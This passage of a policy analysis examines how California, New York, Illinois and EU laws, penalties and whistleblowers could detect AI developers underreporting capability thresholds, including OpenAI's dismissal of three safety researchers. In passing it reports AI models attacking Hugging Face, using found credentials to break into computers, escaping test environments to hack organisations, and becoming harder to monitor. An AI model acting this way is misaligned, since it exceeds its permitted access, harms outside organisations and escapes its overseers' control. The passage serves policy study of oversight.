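Suppose *n* people know about an unreported crossing and each reports it independently with probability *q*. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| People who know | *q* = 1% | *q* = 2% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 99% |

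If each of 50 people has an independent 2% chance (*q*) of reporting, at least one report is more likely than not. In a team of five, *q* would have to be about 18% to give the same chance of a report. Nobody has measured *q* at an AI company, so these figures only show how the chance of a report changes with *q* and the number of people.

The number of people who know may be much smaller than it seems, because hundreds of engineers can use a model while only a few people know that managers think it has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack wasn't available even to the company's own researchers. Anonymity also gives little protection in a small team, since a manager who knows that only five people saw a result can guess who reported it. Restricting a secret to fewer people is therefore likely to reduce *q* as well as *n*.

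Fear of retaliation lowers *q*, each person's chance of reporting. If a dismissal halves *q* from 2% to 1%, the chance of a report from 50 people falls from 64% to 39%. Fear also undermines the assumption that people decide independently. If each person has a 4% chance of reporting at half of all companies, and nobody dares to report at the other half, the average is still 2%, but the chance that 50 people at a randomly chosen company produce a report is only about 44%.

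Employees can also embolden each other. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. A thousand people are harder to punish than one, but signing a letter about policy is very different from disclosing a confidential result.

Outsiders can use the same formula to interpret silence. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding a crossing, and ignore false reports for now. If 50 people would know and none has reported anything, the chance falls to about 2%. If only five would know, it falls only to 4.5%. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore mildly reassuring about a model that the whole company uses, but provides almost no reassurance about one confined to a small team.

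New York's city council has considered giving whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, which would raise *q*. Before a hearing in October, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). A city council isn't among SB 53's permitted recipients. Section 1102.5 does protect testimony to a public body holding a hearing, but a Californian employee would need a lawyer to say whether that extends to one in New York.

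### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

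OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said publicly that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not name the policies or the information.

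The researchers replied on October 8 with an open letter and separate posts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In the letter, the three added that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it. She also said she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three denied leaking a story to *The Information* about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor.

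The accounts differ most over METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details or other reasons and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face inquiry when it answered Forlini. METR declined to comment to NPR.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the researchers' letter as saying that OpenAI's internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the inquiry. This may explain part of the conflict, because a researcher could easily break a rule in good faith while policies were still being written, and a company that wanted to remove that person could find the violation afterwards. Bot Mutiny found no outside review of either account, and the public evidence doesn't show which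 is right.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules, because a company that lets evaluators see its secrets has to trust the staff who deal with those evaluators. It can support outside evaluation and still dismiss someone who ignores its rules. It may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But the remaining staff can't tell which conversations would get them fired, so careful employees will probably have fewer of them. That would lower *q* even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

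The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. In a September 9 letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit of the attack. OpenAI replied to the researchers that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with their recommendations.

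According to press reports, the letter was mainly about monitoring models and working with evaluators, not about a capability threshold that OpenAI had failed to report. It still shows a gap in SB 53, whose whistleblower section doesn't clearly protect routine conversations like these, from which evaluators learn a great deal. Even if Korbak's account is right, he was doing assigned work rather than reporting a violation, and METR isn't on the list of protected recipients.

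### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention without disclosing a secret. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On September 8, he announced his resignation from Anthropic, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure on them, but did not call it fake. Within three days of his announcement, Solender (2026) reported alarm among lawmakers in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

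On October 5, Coxon told the New York council that AI companies had a "startup mindset" and fixed things only after breaking them. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. These are judgements about the companies' culture and the future, and in the press accounts of his resignation and testimony, he didn't identify a withheld result, a skipped test or a reinterpreted threshold.

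A pretraining researcher would be among the first to know about a stronger model. Outsiders cannot tell whether Coxon knew of no unreported threshold crossing or knew of one and kept it confidential. A dated message in which managers agreed that a model had crossed a threshold would have been more useful for detecting underreporting than any number of general warnings.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This suggests that senior staff at Anthropic can voice alarming opinions and keep their jobs, though it doesn't show that they could publish an internal test score.

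### Partial knowledge, leaks and false alarms

An employee may see an alarming result but not the follow-up that explained it. Someone at Anthropic who saw the first answers to the February survey but not the follow-up conversations could have sincerely reported that the company was hiding dissent. The report would have been partly right, but anyone checking it would have needed the underlying records to tell which part.

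Employees can make those records much easier to find, even at a company that hands over as little in response to subpoenas as California alleges OpenAI did. An investigator who learns from them the date of a meeting and the title of a document can demand that document and will notice if the company doesn't produce it.

The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to employees going to the press than to employees reporting to officials. A journalist may publish a detail that helps a competitor or a thief. SB 53 reduces this risk by limiting who can receive a protected report, and it directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before sharing one. Employees can also leave out the most sensitive material. For example, they could show that a developer concluded in June that its model had crossed a threshold, then denied it in August, without revealing the model's weights or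 training methods.

False alarms become more common as more people can raise them. If each of 50 people has a 0.2% chance of mistakenly reporting a crossing, the chance of at least one false report is about 10% (1 − 0.998^50). If one company in twenty really is hiding a crossing, and the chance of a true report is 64% as before, the probability that a reported company is hiding one is (0.05 × 0.64) / (0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.095), or about 26%. That is five times the initial 5%, and ample reason for an official to ask for records. But about three in four reported companies would not be hiding a crossing, which is a good reason to check reports confidentially before anyone accuses a company in public.

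## Do the penalties for misreporting deter it?

Under SB 53, a company caught hiding that its model had reached a capability milestone would owe California at most $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Whether the fine deters misreporting depends on how much the company gains by misreporting, how likely discovery is, and what else the company would lose. It also depends on whether the misreporting breaks the law, which it often may not.

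### What SB 53 punishes

The bill that the California Legislature passed sets fines for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue if they fail to publish or send a required document, don't report a safety incident, break their own safety framework or make a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

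The false statement rule bars a developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that ran no tests and announced that its model was safe might sincerely believe it, but the attorney general could still argue that the statement was unreasonable.

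SB 53 doesn't directly require a developer to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer sets its own thresholds and must publish its risk assessments only when it releases a model. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but gaining a dangerous capability is not in itself such an incident. So the developer has to report a crossing only if it has committed to in its framework, or if leaving it out would make a required document misleading. The developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state can't reject the change.

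An unreleased model is most likely to appear in the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. But the developer can replace the three-month schedule for these summaries with another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly lets the office pass incident reports and employees' reports to other parts of government, but that permission doesn't mention the summaries. If the office reads it strictly, the attorney general may never see the document most likely to reveal a hidden milestone.

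The false statement rule might catch little underreporting, as Anthropic's August 2026 report shows. To win a case over the statement "not yet by a factor of 2", the attorney general would have to show that it was misleading even though it matched the company's best estimate, and then overcome the good-faith exemption. He would also have to show that a threshold about AI research concerns a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The case would probably fail, and the company would then pay no penalty for the best-documented example of underreporting.

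Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and made the risk assessments of internal models confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Losing the audits and the public assessments probably reduced deterrence more than the smaller fine did, because both would have made misreporting easier to detect.

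### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March that brought it close to California's law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same false statement rule and exemption as California's. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the new amounts "modest".

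The rest of New York's law is better suited to finding a hidden crossing. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second condition means a developer can't delay the deadline by putting off a conclusion. Developers also need the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal summaries, and the state must consider sending those summaries to its attorney general.

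New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the office can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has led on cybersecurity enforcement for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The law allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to report crossing a capability milestone without waiting for the legislature, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

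Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with the same fines as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a ban on false statements, with a good-faith exception and no right for private parties to sue. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the state receives only a redacted report and has no explicit right to the full one. The audit concerns compliance, so if a framework defines a threshold vaguely, an auditor might approve the developer's conduct without deciding whether a model had crossed that threshold.

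The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 covers negligent as well as intentional breaches, and giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks.

The AI Act also comes closest to requiring developers to report when a model crosses a capability milestone. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. But SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, all of which are already past the EU threshold. The notification therefore gives no warning of later milestones, such as a doubling in the pace of AI research.

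| Law | In force | Maximum fine | When a false statement is punishable | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Unless made in good faith and reasonable | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as California | None required |
| Illinois | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Good-faith exception | Yearly audit from 2028 |
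| EU AI Act | Fines since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If intentional or negligent | Commission can evaluate models |

### Enforcement so far

No regulator has publicly fined a developer for misreporting a capability threshold. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. California has taken no public action on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. The California Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September and sued the company over it in November, but the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

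Alabama has no law like SB 53, but in August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the same attack. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena cites only a deceptive trade practices statute. Two of its sixteen requests cover other incidents in which OpenAI's models used credentials they found on a public service or broke into computers. A state can therefore demand internal records without an AI law, but it still has to connect what it finds to a deceived consumer. That is harder when nobody outside the company can use the model than when the product is on sale.

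According to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The investigations would concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. So far the Commission has sent only requests for information, and it is still assessing the replies.

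Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, since the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers had contested the Act's reach in October. If the research exemption covers a model until its release, a company could spend months using a model that had crossed a capability threshold before the Commission had any power over it.

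Congress is considering proposals for stronger powers but has passed none. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. DLA Piper describes another draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal government license and oversee private auditors.

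The SAFE AI Act would do the most to detect a milestone that a company had hidden, because its evaluators could see a model before the company decided to sell it. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. MONITOR's approval requirement replaces the company's decision with the government's, but it would come too late if the model had already been used for months to speed up research.

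None of the three proposals Transformer describes would override stronger state laws. But a White House executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

### When does misreporting pay?

A company that cares only about money will misreport when the gain from doing so, *G*, exceeds the expected fine, *pF*, where *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the misreporting and fine the company. The table gives the lowest *p* that would deter such a company. The gains are invented for illustration, and the EU row assumes a turnover of $20 billion, which makes the maximum fine $600 million.

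| Maximum fine | *G* = $0.5 million | *G* = $10 million | *G* = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 50% | Never deters | Never deters |
| $3 million (New York or Illinois, repeat violation) | 17% | Never deters | Never deters |
| $10 million (SB 53 before the cut) | 5% | 100% | Never deters |
| $600 million (EU) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 17% |

If the company gained $10 million by misreporting, California's fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, because it would still come out $9 million ahead. Under the EU's maximum fine, a detection chance of about 1.7% would be enough to deter it (10 / 600). A gain of $10 million is also low for a developer of this size, which earns that much in less than four and a half hours. Avoiding even a short delay to a major release could be worth more.

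The chance of a fine is lower than the chance that somebody notices the misreporting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone notices, a 30% chance that the authorities then pursue it, and a 30% chance that they can prove a violation. Then *p* is 4.5%, and with maximum fines, the expected fine is $45,000 in California and $27 million in the EU. But regulators rarely start with the maximum. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, the expected fine would be $2.7 million, which is too little to deter misreporting.

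California might be able to fine a developer more than once for the same false claim, because SB 53 doesn't say what counts as one violation. If the claim appeared in a system card, a framework update and four quarterly summaries, the attorney general could argue that the developer had committed six violations. At a 4.5% chance of punishment, though, he would need more than 220 violations for the expected fine to cancel out a $10 million gain.

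A developer exposed for misreporting may lose more than the fine, because customers may leave, partners may cancel contracts, and investors may sell their shares. If *L* is the total of these additional losses and *r* is the chance of exposure, misreporting pays only when *G* > *pF* + *rL*. Exposure doesn't require a court case, so *r* should be higher than *p*. If *r* is 10%, losses of about $100 million, or half a percent of the developer's annual revenue, would deter it from misreporting for a $10 million gain, even with California's fine.

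For a large company, then, the risk to its reputation probably deters misreporting more than SB 53 does. It is hard to say how much more, because nobody has measured *L*, and customers may care more about what a model can do than about how its developer classified it. Contracts could make the loss more predictable. A large customer, an insurer or a government could require a developer to guarantee its statements about thresholds, and reserve the right to cancel if they proved false.

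Investors already have a similar protection, since they can sue over a misleading prospectus. In November, Anthropic told its investors that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, which conveyed more doubt than its public statement in August. Fear of lawsuits may have made the company more candid, but the evidence had also changed between the two statements, so the difference doesn't show that it did.

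Reporting that a model has crossed a capability milestone can be profitable, because investors and recruits see that the company is ahead. OpenAI announced on its own that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. Companies are most tempted to misreport when a crossing would force them to delay a release, restrict a product or pause development.

### Why a developer might prefer not to test

The first version of the RAISE Act barred false or misleading statements only if the developer made them *knowingly*, according to the National Law Review. This gives developers a reason to avoid learning what their models can do, because a company that never tests a model can't knowingly misstate the result.

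Raising the fine can strengthen this incentive. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of showing that a model has crossed a capability milestone. Reporting the crossing would cost the developer $10 million, and lying about it would carry a 4.5% chance of a fine.

| Fine for a known falsehood | What the developer would do after a crossing | Expected cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Lie, at an expected cost of $45,000 | About $1.0 million |
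| $600 million | Report, at a cost of $10 million | $4 million |

The larger fine makes a developer that has tested report truthfully, but it also quadruples what the developer saves by not testing. Real companies have other reasons to test, such as improving their products and avoiding disasters, and many of their staff care about safety, so the incentive not to test is more likely to affect when and how hard they test than whether they do. A weak test may be safer for a company than no test, because it gives some evidence that a reassuring statement was reasonable.

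The current laws in California and New York reduce the problem by requiring statements to be reasonable as well as sincere. They don't remove it, because a company that hasn't assessed an internal model has nothing to summarise for the state, and saying nothing rarely counts as a false statement. Skipping an assessment is a violation if the company's framework promised it, but this gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises monthly tests breaks its word whenever it misses one, which it could hardly do if it had written that it "may consider" testing. New York requires a framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", which may help if the state enforces it.

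A separate fine for not testing would work better, because a missing test is much easier to detect than a false conclusion. In the example, testing costs the developer $4 million on average under the larger fine. If regulators had a 90% chance of noticing and punishing a missing test, a fine above $4.4 million (4 / 0.9) would make testing the cheaper choice. That is less than 1% of the EU's maximum fine but more than four times California's.

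### Which remedies would help?

Mandatory tests would remove the excuse of ignorance, but a law that named particular tests would soon be out of date. RE-Bench went from hard to nearly saturated within about a year. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandated transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law could specify only which models to test and how often, such as the most capable model in internal use every three months, and let a regulator or outside evaluators choose the tests.

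That would require expertise and powers that California doesn't yet have. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government verifies their claims, and calls on the state to strengthen its evaluation system. Under SB 53, officials can read companies' reports and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives them no power to test a model or order an audit.

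A duty to investigate would suit cases where no test can settle whether a developer has crossed a threshold. New York's wording for incidents could serve as a model. A developer that learned facts suggesting it had plausibly crossed the threshold would have a fixed time to investigate and tell the state what it had found, even if it remained unsure. In February, five of the 16 Anthropic employees who answered the survey initially gave an answer that pointed to higher risk. In August, one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Either finding could reasonably have triggered the duty. Under this rule, the state would have learned in August that Anthropic thought a doubling was plausible, instead of relying on METR to say so in November.

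The drawback is that lawmakers would have to decide how much suspicion should trigger a notice. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive one about every new model, but if it is too high, the duty adds little to the company's own judgement.

Signed attestations would make a named person responsible for each report. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one. The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the company would treat a $1 million fine as a cost of business. Signatories also tend to ask their subordinates for written assurances, which creates the dated records that investigators need. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already make the final determination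 in its capability assessments, so they would be the obvious signatories.

The usefulness of an attestation depends on its wording. An officer who trusts a weak test can honestly sign that no model has crossed a capability threshold. Officers would reveal more by certifying facts, such as which models staff are using, which tests the company ran and when, and the highest estimate that any internal assessment produced. It is much easier to prove that a statement of fact is false than that an opinion about a threshold is wrong. Illinois takes a small step in this direction by requiring auditors to examine whether developers have given named senior staff real authority over compliance.

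Lighter penalties for prompt correction would help a company that discovers its earlier denial was wrong, but the discount has to be very large. If staying silent carries a 4.5% chance of the full fine, correcting the record is cheaper only if the reduced fine is below 4.5% of the full one, so halving the fine would achieve almost nothing. Competition authorities have learned this with cartels, and the first member to confess can often escape a fine entirely.

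Full leniency for companies that correct false statements tempts them to deny that a model has crossed a capability threshold, launch the product and then correct the record. To prevent this, a law could limit leniency to companies that correct a statement within, say, 30 days of learning that it was wrong and before any inquiry begins. SB 53 allows developers to amend their incident reports but does not promise a lower penalty for doing so.

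### The case against harsh penalties

A fine that is too large can make warnings worthless, because developers will report even weak suspicions. Under a law without a good-faith exemption, a developer could be fined for denying a crossing that turned out to be real. If the chance of a crossing is *c*, the chance of being punished for denying a real one is *p*, and the fine is *F*, then denial has an expected cost of *cpF*. A developer that would lose *G* by reporting will therefore report once *c* exceeds *G* / (*pF*). With a $10 million cost of reporting, a 4.5% chance of punishment and a $600 million fine, it reports when *c* passes 37%, which might be a sensible level for an early warning. With a $3 billion fine, it reports at about 7%, and a report at that level would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

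Companies may also publish less. SB 53 punishes misleading statements but not silence outside the required documents, so each statement a company volunteers adds to its legal risk. Companies have volunteered much of the best evidence about thresholds. Anthropic, for example, let METR read both versions of its August report. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, a careful lawyer might advise a company never to let an outsider compare two versions of a report.

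Defensive silence can also spread inside a company. Alabama "wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern", according to a headline in The Next Web. The state may want to find witnesses, but an employee who expects to be on such a list may raise the next concern in conversation instead of in writing. There would then be no written record that could prove what the company knew and when. Whistleblower protections help only partly, because they cover what happens after someone has spoken up.

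Some judgements are also too uncertain to punish fairly. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's records and still couldn't determine whether the July models had crossed the threshold. A court would have no better evidence, and a large fine for getting the answer wrong would punish developers who made honest mistakes as well as those who lied.

These objections apply mainly to fines for mistaken judgements. They are much weaker against fines for skipping a required test, leaving a model off a list or withholding a record, because a company knows whether it has done these things and an auditor can check. Lawmakers could set high fines for these failures and keep the good-faith exemption for judgements about whether a model has crossed the threshold. A company would then have little to fear from an honest mistake, but it couldn't escape a fine by avoiding the evidence.
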